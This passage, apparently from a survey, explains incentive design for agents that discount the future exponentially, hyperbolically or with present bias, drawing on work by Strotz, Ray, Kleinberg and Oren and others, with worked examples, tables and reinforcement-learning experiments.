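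Savas and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with random rewards and an agent that looked one step ahead. Without incentives, the agent moved back and forth between two squares forever. The designer wanted it to reach the opposite corner. The shortest route took 8 steps and cost 12 in incentives, while the cheapest took 10 steps and cost 9, because it passed through squares where the agent had less to give up.

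On another grid, the agent planned four steps ahead and the designer wanted it to visit three places in a set order. The designer paid just over 2 for the first step and only token amounts after that. One token payment made the agent stand still for a step, so it began its next plan on a square with no reward reachable within four steps. Following the designer's route then meant giving up no reward that the agent took into account. An exponential discounter would still have given some weight to rewards more than four steps away.

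A designer who knows the agent's rewards and planning horizon can use linear programmes to find the cheapest incentives for reaching a target, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The designer chooses the route here too, but has no fixed budget. Finding the cheapest way to a target is much easier than finding the most valuable set of actions that a given sum can buy.

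### When the agent's preferences are hidden

Reddi and Brunskill's landlord doesn't know how much the tenant minds a cooler flat, but learns more from each answer to an offer. If the tenant refuses 4 and accepts 7, and offers come in whole numbers, the smallest acceptable offer is 5, 6 or 7. A lower offer might save money every day from now on, but a refusal means another day of expensive heating. With one alternative action and ten possible offers, there are only 55 unbroken ranges in which the smallest acceptable offer could lie, so a computer can work out the best next offer exactly.

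This works because the tenant is myopic. A patient tenant might refuse an acceptable offer today in the hope of a better one tomorrow.

Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, suppose that the designer has a list of possible agent types, each with its own rewards, and wants to lead the agent to a target at the lowest worst-case cost. They assume a myopic agent and show that the problem is no easier for one with a longer finite horizon. The problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. It becomes somewhat easier to compute if the designer fixes the offer for each state in advance, but the designer then can't use what the agent's earlier responses reveal. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

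| Designer's aim | What the designer knows | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a given policy | The agent's rewards | Linear programme |
| Get the most useful policy within a budget | The agent's rewards | NP-hard |
| Reach a target at least cost | The agent's rewards and horizon | Polynomial time |
| Reach a target, with offers fixed in advance | A list of possible types | NP-complete |
| Reach a target, with offers that adapt | A list of possible types | PSPACE-hard |
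| Reach a target, when one type always needs the largest incentive | A list of possible types | Polynomial time |

The last case is easy because the designer can treat every agent as the most demanding type.

Small versions of the harder problems are solvable. For a shop selling four products to three types of customer, a computer found the best fixed discounts in 0.4 seconds. The shop first discounts a product that matters little to any type, then discounts all the others, and the customer's choice reveals their type. For a ride-sharing company directing drivers among 54 areas of Austin, Texas, the exact method ran out of memory after six hours, but an approximate method took 26 minutes and found incentives that cost at most 1.52 times the optimum.

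### One bonus for many dates

Suppose an agent has a job for ten dates, numbered 0 to 9. At each date it could steal 1 from the till and lose the job. The designer can pay it at each date for not stealing. Assume each payment depends only on the agent's conduct at that date, as if a dismissed agent could immediately get an identical job. Stealing then costs the agent one payment, so each payment must exceed 1, and the total is just over 10 at any discount factor.

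The designer could instead promise one bonus at date 10, which any lapse forfeits. At date t, a bonus of B is worth γ^(10−t) · B to the agent. This is smallest at date 0, so a bonus that deters the agent then will also deter it at every later date. The bonus must exceed

1/γ¹⁰.

The required bonus is 1/γ¹⁰, which is 1.67 at γ = 0.95 and 1,024 at γ = 0.5. The two schemes have the same total when 1/γ¹⁰ = 10, at γ ≈ 0.79. The bonus is the cheaper way to deter an agent more patient than this, and separate payments are cheaper for a less patient one.

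These totals leave out the designer's own discounting. If the designer discounts at the agent's rate, the bonus costs 1 in present value at every γ. No scheme can cost less, because the agent can always take 1 at date 0. Separate payments cost about 8 in present value at γ = 0.95 and 2 at γ = 0.5, so the bonus is always cheaper. If the designer's discount factor is instead fixed at 0.95, the two schemes cost the same at γ ≈ 0.77.

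The assumption about separate payments makes a large difference. Suppose that an agent who takes the 1 also loses all later payments. At date 9 the designer must still pay it 1. At date 8 the agent already stands to lose that 1, which is worth γ to it, so a payment of 1 − γ is enough. The same is true at every earlier date, and the total comes to 1 + 9(1 − γ):

| Discount factor γ | Separate payments | Final bonus | Payments that end after any lapse |
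|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.87 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9.31 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,024 | 5.5 |

For any discount factor below 1, paying at every date and stopping after a lapse costs less in total than paying a final bonus. The bonus saves money because one lapse forfeits the reward for all ten dates, but the designer can get that advantage without making the agent wait until the end.

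### Why employers still defer pay

The scheme in the last column requires the designer to see a lapse in time to withhold that date's payment, which employers often can't do. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray (2002) models an employee who can take the day's wage and shirk, and an employer who finds out only at the end of the day. The employee gets today's wage either way, so only later pay gives a reason to work today. Ray notes that Lazear and other economists argued in the early 1980s that employers would tend to shift pay towards the later part of a working relationship.

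In Ray's model, the employer and employee have the same discount factor. If the employer expects to keep some profit from tomorrow onwards, it can promise part of that profit to the employee. The employee then has more to lose by shirking today and will agree to work harder. The extra output can repay the employer for the promise and still leave the employee better off. An agreement is therefore inefficient if such a trade is still possible.

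Ray proves that every efficient agreement must reach the employee's best terms within a finite number of dates. If nothing restricts pay or hours, this happens by the second date. It takes longer if each day's wage must at least cover the effort of that day's work. In that case, the employee first works harder and harder for a wage that only just covers the effort, then permanently receives higher pay. An employer with more bargaining power can make the first phase last longer. If the employee has all the bargaining power, the best terms begin at once. The same reasoning applies to a lender whose borrower could default, and there the loans grow over time.

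The result holds for a middle range of discount factors. A very patient employee would work the ideal hours without deferred pay, while a very impatient one could not be trusted to keep any agreement. Suppose h units of work produce h in output and give the employee a disutility of h²/2, and a dismissed employee earns nothing elsewhere. The ideal amount of work is then 1 unit, but the promise of future pay can motivate at most 2γ units. This limit is 0.6 units at γ = 0.3 and reaches the ideal at γ = 0.5.

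Deferring payment also discourages the agent from quitting. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) considers an agent that reports private information in each period, and shows that the principal can move all payments to the last period without weakening the incentive to report truthfully. The agent expects the same total, but at every intermediate date more of it is still unpaid. If the agent discounted future payments, the postponed payments would have to be larger.

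But the employer may also be tempted to break the agreement. In Ray's model, the employer's profit rises during the early phase and falls to zero once the higher pay begins, so an employer with no reputation to protect loses nothing by ending the relationship at that point.

A designer may also delay payment because evidence of the agent's effort takes time to arrive. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) studies a principal who pays an agent to control a system and judges the agent's effort from how the system behaves. The principal makes a single payment at time T, which each party discounts at its own rate. If the principal's discount factor is 0.95 and the agent's is 0.9, waiting 20 steps nearly triples the present cost of giving the agent the same incentive, before allowing for the agent's dislike of risk. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence improves enough to justify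 the added cost. Inderst and Opp find that the best contract for an impatient agent who doesn't mind risk rewards only the best possible performance, on at most two dates.

### When the agent is less patient than the designer

Ray's argument for later pay relies on both parties discounting equally. In the ten-date example, suppose the agent's discount factor γ is 0.5 and the designer's is 0.95. The final bonus of 1,024 then costs the designer 613 in present value, compared with 4.3 for the payments that end after any lapse.

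Even splitting the bonus in two lowers the cost considerably. Bonuses of just over 31 at date 5 and 32 at date 10, both forfeited if the agent lapses, deter it at every date and have a present cost of 43. The amount the agent stands to lose doubles at each date, from 1 at date 0 to 16 at date 4, falls back to 1 once it has received the first bonus, and then rises again. The single bonus costs more because much of the money deters the agent far more than necessary at the later dates.

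Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, study long-term contracts with an agent who is less patient than the principal. They find that the best contracts generically oscillate between favouring the principal and favouring the agent, even without random changes in the environment.

An earlier version of the paper, *Impatience vs. incentives* (2014), attributes this to two opposing forces. Because the agent cares less about the distant future than the principal does, both can gain if the agent takes its share early and the principal takes more later. But if this continued, the agent would have little left to look forward to and no reason to keep its side of the agreement. The contract therefore has to shift back in the agent's favour to maintain incentives, as in Ray's model. Alternating between terms that favour the agent and terms that favour the principal allows both to gain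 from early payment while still giving the agent a reason to keep the agreement.

In that version, the contract oscillates only when the two forces conflict strongly, and otherwise settles into a steady state. Ray's result is a limiting case. A designer's best response to an impatient agent can therefore be to repeat the deferred reward at intervals, so that the agent regularly collects what it has earned and then starts earning the next reward. The agent in these models knows how it will discount in future, whereas a present-biased agent may overestimate its own later patience, as Chatterjee and Garrett point out.

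## A hyperbolic discounter that changes its mind

A hyperbolic discounter can change its ranking of two rewards with fixed dates as those dates approach, which economists and psychologists call preference reversal. The designer can therefore influence the agent by changing when it has to choose, as well as by adding rewards.

### How the plan reverses

Suppose the agent in the running example discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so that a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t). At the fork it can take 6 at once or 10 two steps later. Its valuation of the two options changes as the fork approaches:

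| Steps until the fork | Value of the default | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/6 = 1 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| 2 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 |
| 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

Five steps before the fork, the hyperbolic agent plans to take the alternative. Two steps before the fork it is indifferent, and at the fork it takes the default reward of 6. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 values the default at 2.4 times the alternative both five steps before the fork (0.19 and 0.08) and at the fork (6 and 2.5).

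For other values of k, the hyperbolic agent is indifferent when the fork is 3 − 1/k steps away. If k is below 1/3, the agent prefers the alternative even at the fork. It also prefers the alternative whenever the fork is more than three steps away, however large k is.

A quasi-hyperbolic agent with a present bias of β = 1/2 and no further discounting (γ = 1) values the two options at 3 and 5 at every step before the fork, and changes its mind only at the fork itself, where the values become 6 and 5. *It will be worth it, in the end* also illustrates that hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting both predict reversals, though their curves have different shapes.

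### What a late reward costs

The price rule still applies at the fork, with the agent's own weights in place of γ^d. The designer divides the default's lead by the weight of a reward at the chosen delay:

| Agent | Needed at once | One step later | Two steps later | Ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 3,584 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 8 | 29.3 |
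| Present-biased, β = 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each step of delay doubles the reward needed to change the exponential agent's choice, whereas for the hyperbolic agent each step adds a constant 2.67. The first step therefore doubles the reward the hyperbolic agent needs, while the tenth raises it by only a tenth. For the present-biased agent, the designer should give the reward immediately if possible, and otherwise can choose any later date.

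The effect of a cap on rewards also depends on how the agent discounts. If no reward can exceed 10, the designer can place a large enough reward up to two steps away for the hyperbolic agent, and doubling the cap to 20 extends this to six steps. For the exponential agent, doubling the cap adds only one step. For the present-biased agent, the designer can place the reward at any delay as long as the cap is above 2.

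Hyperbolic weights eventually fall more slowly than exponential ones, so a designer who discounts exponentially can save money by paying very late. If the designer has a discount factor of 0.9, the present cost of a sufficient reward for the hyperbolic agent rises from 2.67 to about 10.3 at a delay of eight or nine steps, then falls, and is below 2.67 from 34 steps onwards. But this saving requires the designer to promise a reward of more than 93 and the agent to believe the promise.

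### Choosing in advance

The hyperbolic agent needs no extra reward if it makes a binding choice five steps before the fork, because at that point it prefers the alternative. The same is true at any date more than two steps before the fork. One step before, the agent values the default at 3 and the alternative at 2.5, so the designer would have to give it a reward of just over 0.5 when it commits. That is still much less than the 2.67 needed at the fork. The present-biased agent will commit without extra reward even one step before.

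An early choice doesn't have this effect on an exponential agent. Five steps ahead, the agent with γ = 0.5 still prefers the default by 0.11, which is the 3.5 it would demand at the fork, discounted over five steps.

The binding must be strong enough to hold after the agent changes its mind. At the fork, the hyperbolic agent would give up as much as 2.67 in reward to escape its choice. A penalty for taking the default must therefore exceed 2.67 if it comes immediately, 5.33 if it comes one step later and 8 if it comes two steps later, the same amounts as for rewards. A sufficient penalty takes nothing from the agent as long as it keeps to its choice.

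Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, called this strategy precommitment and found many examples of it. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid little interest, and Strotz himself took his nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. The United States Army combined commitment with early reward by offering volunteers a furlough that began the day they enlisted, so they were committed at once but took their leave before starting their service.

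Strotz asked why people don't precommit more often, and attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose that in the running example the 10 has a 20 per cent chance of becoming unavailable after the agent gives up the 6. Five steps ahead, the alternative is then worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the same as the default, so the agent no longer gains by binding itself.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

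A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. It plans to take the alternative, sees no need to bind itself, and takes the 6 when it gets to the fork. A sophisticated agent expects to change its mind, so five steps ahead it would give up to 0.25 of immediate reward for a binding choice, the difference between 1.25 and 1.

Suppose instead that the agent cannot bind itself and must pay a fee of 1.1 to enter the path five steps before the fork. The naive agent expects to collect the 10, so it values the path at 1.25 and pays. At the fork it takes the 6, which was worth only 1 to it when it paid the fee. The sophisticated agent expects to take the 6, so it values the path at 1 and stays out. Strotz called this strategy consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually carry out.

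At the fork, the two agents act alike because neither has a later choice to predict, so both need the same extra 2.67. Even if either agent plans to take the alternative, a designer should keep that extra reward available unless the agent has bound itself to the plan. The difference between the agents matters more when one task leads to another, because a naive agent can then start work it will later abandon.

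An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can still be impatient. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) summarises the economist David Laibson's result that sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic savers save less than exponential ones. Sophisticated savers know that their later selves will overspend, but they also give extra weight to their own immediate consumption.

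Theorists often treat a sophisticated agent as a series of players, one for each step. They look for an equilibrium, a policy that no player would gain by departing from if all the others follow it. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies when such equilibria exist and how to compute them. In the running example, the equilibrium is to take the 6, because only the player at the fork decides.

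### Why only exponential weights keep a plan stable

Strotz considered a person who divides a fixed stock of goods over a period and may revise the plan at any time. The person weights each date by how far away it is. Strotz proved that the person will always keep to the original plan only if the weights are exponential.

The reason is easiest to see when time moves in discrete steps. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away, with w(0) = 1. The person divides goods between two successive dates by comparing the dates' weights. If the first date is n steps away, the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is w(n+1)/w(n). One step later, the ratio for the same two dates is w(n)/w(n−1). The original plan stays the best one only if these two ratios are equal for every n ≥ 1. The ratio is then a constant γ, so w(n) = γⁿ.

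For hyperbolic weights with k = 1, the ratio of each weight to the one before it is 1/2 at the first step and 10/11 at the tenth. An agent therefore values equal rewards on two successive distant dates almost equally, but once the first date arrives, it values the later reward only half as much as the immediate one.

The theorem concerns weights that depend on distance from the present. Strotz pointed out that a person may also value champagne more on a birthday than on other days. That preference is tied to the calendar date and doesn't change as the day approaches, so it causes no reversal.

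### How an unknown risk gives a hyperbolic curve

Peter Sozou derived the hyperbolic curve from an unknown but constant risk in 1998, and Fedus and colleagues restate his derivation. If λ is the hazard rate, the risk of dying per unit of time, then the agent's chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), which corresponds to γ = e^(−λ).

If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, their density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The weight on a reward at time t is the average chance of survival:

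∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) · 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

But this agent keeps to its plan if it learns from surviving. With k = 1, it expects a hazard rate of 1 at the start. After surviving five steps, it expects a hazard rate of only 1/6, and its chance of surviving two more steps is (1/8)/(1/6) = 0.75. The 10 is therefore worth 7.5 at the fork, so the agent refuses the 6. It would take the 6 only if it reached the fork before step 2, when it would still think waiting too risky.

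Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, distinguish two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". In one, an agent is more patient when choosing between distant rewards than between near ones. In the other, it becomes less patient about the same pair of rewards as they approach. Sozou's model explains the first pattern, but it predicts that the agent becomes more patient as the rewards approach.

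Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that, in general, an agent can show diminishing impatience without changing its plans. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly and discounts exponentially for time itself, apart from risk, will keep to its plans whatever pattern of risk it faces. It will show diminishing impatience whenever the hazard rate falls over time. For example, someone who has kept a promise for a year is unlikely to break it in the following week.

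The agent that reverses its preference and the agent that learns from surviving give the same answers when a designer asks them on a single day about near and distant rewards. Both prefer 6 now to 10 in two steps, and 10 in seven steps to 6 in five. To tell them apart, the designer has to ask again when the distant pair is near. Halevy noted in 2005 that every experiment he knew of had questioned people at only one point in time.

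### Is it irrational to change one's mind?

Reversals are usually argued to be irrational because a trader can exploit them. Suppose a naive agent with k = 1 holds a claim to the default. Five steps ahead, it would pay 0.2 to exchange this for the alternative. At the fork, it would pay 2.5 to change back. It ends with the same 6 it started with, less the 2.7 it paid. A sophisticated agent would refuse the first trade unless it could rule out the second.

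Strotz also saw nothing clearly irrational in having preferences that conflict over time, but thought that a rational person must take the conflict into account. He doubted that anyone could say which of a person's successive selves should prevail, and compared them to brothers who take turns managing a family estate. He suggested trusting people's decisions about dates that are all at least a couple of years away, and worrying about decisions that accept later losses for immediate pleasure. A designer who asks for a commitment well before the fork follows this advice.

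There is also an axiomatic argument for exponential discounting. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Koopmans derived it in 1960 from impatience and stationarity. Stationarity means the choice between two rewards depends on the delay between them, not on how far away the pair is. A hyperbolic discounter violates this by definition, so the argument persuades only those who already accept stationarity as a requirement of rationality.

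In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a forward-looking agent should care about its overall well-being at every future date, including what it will be looking forward to then. They conclude that such an agent is necessarily time inconsistent, so consistency should not be treated as the mark of a forward-looking agent.

For example, suppose an agent's well-being is its current reward, plus half its well-being one step ahead, a quarter of its well-being two steps ahead, and so on. A reward one step ahead has weight 1/2. A reward two steps ahead has a direct weight of 1/4, and also raises the agent's well-being one step ahead, which adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Its total weight is therefore also 1/2, as is that of every later reward. The present-biased agent in the table of prices has the same weights. If the agent cared only about its well-being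 one step ahead, apart from its current reward, the weights on future rewards would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which is exponential discounting.

Dasgupta and Maskin describe a case in which switching is the best choice. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a more rewarding blackberry bush that will probably ripen later, though either might ripen early. As time passes and neither ripens, the chance of an early meal falls. This lowers the expected value of watching the blackberries more, because they are worth more, so the bird does better to switch to the raspberries.

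Suppose the raspberries are worth 6 and should ripen at step 5, while the blackberries are worth 10 and should ripen at step 7. Seen from the start, each bush has a 10 per cent chance of ripening in any given earlier step, and crows have about a 30 per cent chance of eating the fruit in each step. At the start, the raspberries have an expected value of 1.9 and the blackberries 2.9. If neither has ripened or disappeared before step 5, the expected values at that step are 6 for the raspberries and 5.9 for the blackberries, so the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. It therefore has no reason to commit to the blackberries beforehand, and a designer who forced it to would make it worse off.

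Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals an urge to switch that suits situations where the timing of rewards is uncertain. The urge leads to mistakes when rewards arrive at fixed times, as in a laboratory. In the experiments they describe, a pigeon chose between a small early portion of food and a larger late one, and could change its choice later. It could also peck a key that removed the option to change. Few pigeons used that key much at first. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched from the larger portion to the smaller. This fits the theory, though it doesn't prove that the urge evolved for the reason given. It also suggests that an agent may accept a binding choice more readily after it has reversed itself a few times.

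### Building a hyperbolic learner from exponential ones

Standard reinforcement learning relies on exponential discounting. The algorithm estimates an action's value from the reward that follows plus γ times the value of the next state, and this shortcut needs the same γ at every step. Fedus and colleagues got round the problem by treating a hyperbolic curve as an average of exponential ones. For k = 1,

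∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1+t).

An agent can therefore learn a separate value for each of many discount factors in the usual way, then average them. In the running example, five learners with discount factors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 value the 10 at 0.1, 0.9, 2.5, 4.9 and 8.1. The average is 3.3, close to the hyperbolic value of 3.33. Only the most patient learner would choose the 10 over the 6, and an agent using the average would choose the 6. For other values of k, the method uses a weighted average. In practice, a single neural network processes the agent's observations and has a separate output for each discount factor, so the extra values add little computation.

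The first test was Pathworld, in which the agent makes one choice among several paths. The first path has length 1 and reward 1, the second length 4 and reward 2, the third length 9 and reward 3, and so on. In each episode the agent faces a hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single discount factor tested, 0.975, gave an error of 0.566. An agent using that discount factor still chose the right path, but misjudged the values of others.

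The hyperbolic agent's advantage depends on what it assumes about the hazard. When it assumed a mean hazard twice the true one, its error rose to 0.493. When it assumed half the true one, its error was 0.814, worse than with the best single discount factor. When the researchers instead drew the hazard from a uniform distribution, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 with the best single discount factor. Because the agent makes only one choice per episode in Pathworld, the experiment doesn't test whether it would keep to a plan.

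Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm for Atari video games. The hyperbolic version did better than the original on 14 of 19 games. A version that learned the same set of values but chose actions using only one discount factor did nearly as well, so most of the gain apparently came from learning about several horizons at once rather than from acting hyperbolically. Learning about several horizons seems to give the network a more useful representation of the game.

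Later work found a larger role for how the agent acts. Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, reports experiments on games that generate new levels, so the agent can't know their dangers in advance. Hyperbolic discounting improved results in these games, and learning over several horizons was not enough by itself. Ali adds that an agent able to estimate the hazard rate could use the single discount factor that matches it.

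### Learners that keep to their plans

The agent that Fedus and colleagues built restarts the same discount curve at every step. In the running example, it takes the 6 whenever it reaches the fork, even if it valued the alternative more highly five steps earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* objects that a proper solution must account for the time already elapsed. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent that is unsure of the hazard rate first spends its income, then starts to invest once it has survived long enough to believe the risk is low.

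Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, make the same objection and test a remedy on Atari games. Their agent keeps following the discount curve it had at the start of the game, so its one-step discount factor rises as time passes. If the fork comes at step 5 and k = 1, the next two factors are 6/7 and 7/8. Their product is 0.75, so the 10 is worth 7.5 and the agent takes the alternative. The calculation is the same for Sozou's agent once it has survived five steps. Moghimi and colleagues describe the result as the best plan for an agent that commits at the start.

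The agent that kept to its plan beat the one that started afresh in 39 of 50 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. It still did considerably better when the other agent could also observe the time, so access to the time didn't explain the whole gain. The researchers trained each version three times per game, for a fifth of the usual number of frames. They were comparing the two kinds of hyperbolic agent, not trying to achieve record scores.

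The learner that starts afresh needs an extra reward of 2.67 whenever it reaches the fork. The learner that keeps to its plan needs the same extra reward if the fork comes at the start of the episode, but none if it comes after step 2, so the designer must know how long that learner has been running.

Both methods need a limit on how much the future counts. When k = 1, the hyperbolic weights add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper bound. A reward of 1 at every step forever would therefore have infinite value, and no single incentive could outweigh it. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the one-step discount factor at some value below 1, so that the agent discounts hyperbolically at first and exponentially later.

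## Rewards along a chain of tasks for a present-biased planner

A reward at the end of a long project has to be large enough to keep the agent working at every stage, because the agent can stop at any of them. A present-biased agent gives little weight to the effort of a hard task until that task comes next, then counts it in full. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, modeled such agents in a way that lets a designer work out where they will stop and what would keep them going.

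### Projects as networks of tasks

The model represents a project as a network of states joined by tasks. Each task has a cost and takes the agent from one state of progress to another, and no route leads back to an earlier state. The agent begins at a start state and heads for a goal. It is the naive present-biased agent of the previous section, with no other discounting (γ = 1). At each state it rates every route to the goal at

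cost of the next task + β · (cost of all later tasks),

does the first task on the route that looks cheapest, and then rates the routes again from where it stands.

In Kleinberg and Oren's first example, β = 1/2 and there are three routes, two of which share their first task:

| Costs along the route | Real total | Perceived cost at the start | Perceived cost after the shared task |
|---|---|---|---|
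| 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent starts on the second route, switches to the third after one task, and spends 26 units of effort in total when it could have spent 20.

Procrastination can waste far more effort. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort today and 50% more with each day of delay, while waiting takes none. An agent with β = 1/2 compares 1 today with 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 tomorrow, so it waits. It faces the same tradeoff every day, and after ten days the job takes 58 units. Kleinberg and Oren prove that the waste can grow exponentially with the size of the network only if the network contains a large version of this pattern, a long run of states that each offer their own way to finish. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) found the exact limit in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*. If the network contains no run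 of k such states, the agent's total effort is at most (1/β)^(k−2) times the minimum, or 8 times for k = 5 and β = 1/2.

### Starting and then quitting

Now suppose the agent can quit at any state and receives a reward r on reaching the goal. The agent values the reward at βr throughout, even when only one task remains. It quits if the perceived cost of every route to the goal exceeds βr.

Kleinberg and Oren give the example of two tasks in a row that take 1 and 4 units of effort, with a reward of 7 at the end and β = 1/2. At the start, the agent counts the total effort as 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the reward as 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so it does the first task. The effort of the second task then counts as the full 4, while the reward still counts as only 3.5, so the agent quits and gets no reward for the first task.

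A final reward of 8 fixes this, because it counts as 4, and in this model an indifferent agent carries on. A reward for finishing the first task does not help, however large it is. The agent already has that reward when it decides about the second task, so it still compares a cost of 4 with a final reward that counts as 3.5. The designer could also take 0.5 off the cost of the second task, for instance by paying the agent while it works. This costs half as much as adding 1 to the final reward, because the agent multiplies later rewards by β.

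The same reasoning gives a rule for any chain of tasks. Before each task, the rewards still ahead of the agent must come to at least

(cost of the next task)/β + cost of all later tasks.

In the example, the agent needs at least 1/0.5 + 4 = 6 in reward still to come before it will do the easy task, and at least 4/0.5 = 8 before it will do the hard task that follows, so the designer has to pay the whole 8 at the end. If the hard task came first, the agent would need at least 4/0.5 + 1 = 9 still to come before that task, but only 2 before the easy one. The designer could then pay 7 after the hard task and 2 after the easy one. This order costs the designer 1 more in total but gives the agent most of its reward early.

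If the final reward is at least 6 but below 8, the agent does the first task and then quits, so the designer never has to give the reward. This works for a designer who only wanted the first task, but leaves one who wanted the whole project with half-done work.

### Rewards that the agent never collects

*Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) shows how a designer could do this on purpose. Alice's family wants her to wash the car and doesn't care about her room, but they offer her 10 euros if she washes the car and then cleans her room. For Alice, the effort of washing the car is equivalent to losing 1 euro, and the effort of cleaning the room, after years of neglect, to losing 6. She has β = 1/3.

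Before she starts, Alice values the offer at −1 + (10 − 6)/3 = 1/3, so she washes the car. When it is time to clean the room, the effort counts as the full 6 while the 10 counts as 3.33, so she stops. The family has a clean car and pays nothing. Any promise of at least 9 but below 18 has the same effect. With less than 9 she wouldn't start, and with 18 she would clean the room and collect. If the family paid her just for washing the car, they would have to offer 3.

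An exponential discounter who knows all the costs and rewards in advance never starts the chain and then abandons it. Let V be the value of carrying on once the first job is done. Starting is worth −1 + γV, so the agent starts only if V is positive, in which case it also carries on. Alice values carrying on differently once the first job is done. While the cleaning and the payment are both in the future, β shrinks them equally, and the second job looks like a gain. When it is time to clean, β shrinks only the payment, and the same job looks like a loss of 2.67.

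The condition about known costs matters because an exponential discounter might also wash the car and then stop if it found the room dirtier than it had expected. But in that case the family would need to know something about the room that the agent didn't, whereas with Alice they only need to know β. A sophisticated agent, of the kind that *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) studies, would foresee that it was going to stop, so it would leave the car dirty.

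The family's offer is honest, since they would pay the 10 if Alice cleaned the room. The objection is that they profit from her mistake about what she will choose later. She ends up 1 worse off than if they had offered nothing, and she would have refused the offer if she had known what she would do. Kleinberg and Oren call such arrangements "exploitive" and suggest a version of the problem in which the designer may place rewards only at points the agent will actually reach.

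That restriction would rule out some harmless cases too. Kleinberg and Oren imagine someone who takes up the violin expecting to become a concert violinist. They later give up the hard practice, but they keep playing for pleasure and are glad they started. Like Alice, they were drawn in by a reward they never collected, but what they did get was worth the effort, while Alice got nothing for hers. A designer can test any scheme the same way, by checking whether the rewards the agent will actually collect are worth the effort the agent will actually put in.

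### Dividing the task

If the designer cannot raise the reward, splitting the work into steps may help. Kleinberg and Oren analyse this for a population in which β is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a task takes 12 units of effort and brings a reward worth 16 in the same units. Someone facing the whole task at once does it only if 16β is at least 12. This requires a β of at least 0.75, so 25 per cent of people finish.

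The task can instead be split into a step of cost 4 followed by one of cost 8. The second step requires 8 ≤ 16β, so β must be at least 0.5. The first requires 4 + 8β ≤ 16β, which gives the same minimum. Half of the population now finishes, with the same total work and reward.

To find the best division into k steps, let N be the reward minus all the work still to be done. N is 4 at the start and 16 at the end, and each step raises it by the cost of that step. A person takes a step if its cost is at most β times the new N. This is the same as saying that the old N divided by the new N is at least 1 − β. However the designer divides the task, these ratios multiply to 4/16 = 0.25. The smallest of them decides who finishes, and it is as large as possible when all k ratios are equal, at 0.25^(1/k). That number is also the share of people who finish. In general the share is

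(1 − cost/reward)^(1/k).

| Steps | Costs of the steps | Share who finish | Reward for the same share without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 25% | 16 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | 50% | 24 |
| 3 | 2.35, 3.73, 5.92 | 63% | 32.4 |
| 4 | 1.66, 2.34, 3.31, 4.69 | 71% | 41 |

The steps get harder as the goal gets closer, because a person near the end has less work left to weigh against the reward. Two equal steps of 6 would do worse, since the first would require β ≥ 0.6 and so only 40 per cent would finish.

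Making the first step too easy causes a different problem. If the two steps take 2 and 10 units of effort, 67 per cent of people begin but only 37.5 per cent finish, and those who quit in between get no reward for the first step. The best division makes every step require the same β, so nobody quits halfway.

Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, extend this to networks where the agent can change routes after any step. They assume the designer only suggests how to divide a task, like a teacher who advises starting an essay with the outline or an app that breaks up a to-do list. If the task lies on the lowest-cost route and β = 1/2, the best first step out of two is again a third of the work. The agent then treats the task as if its β were 0.75. With more steps, its present bias on that task gradually disappears. If the designer can divide every task into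 a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, the agent's total cost is within a constant factor of the minimum.

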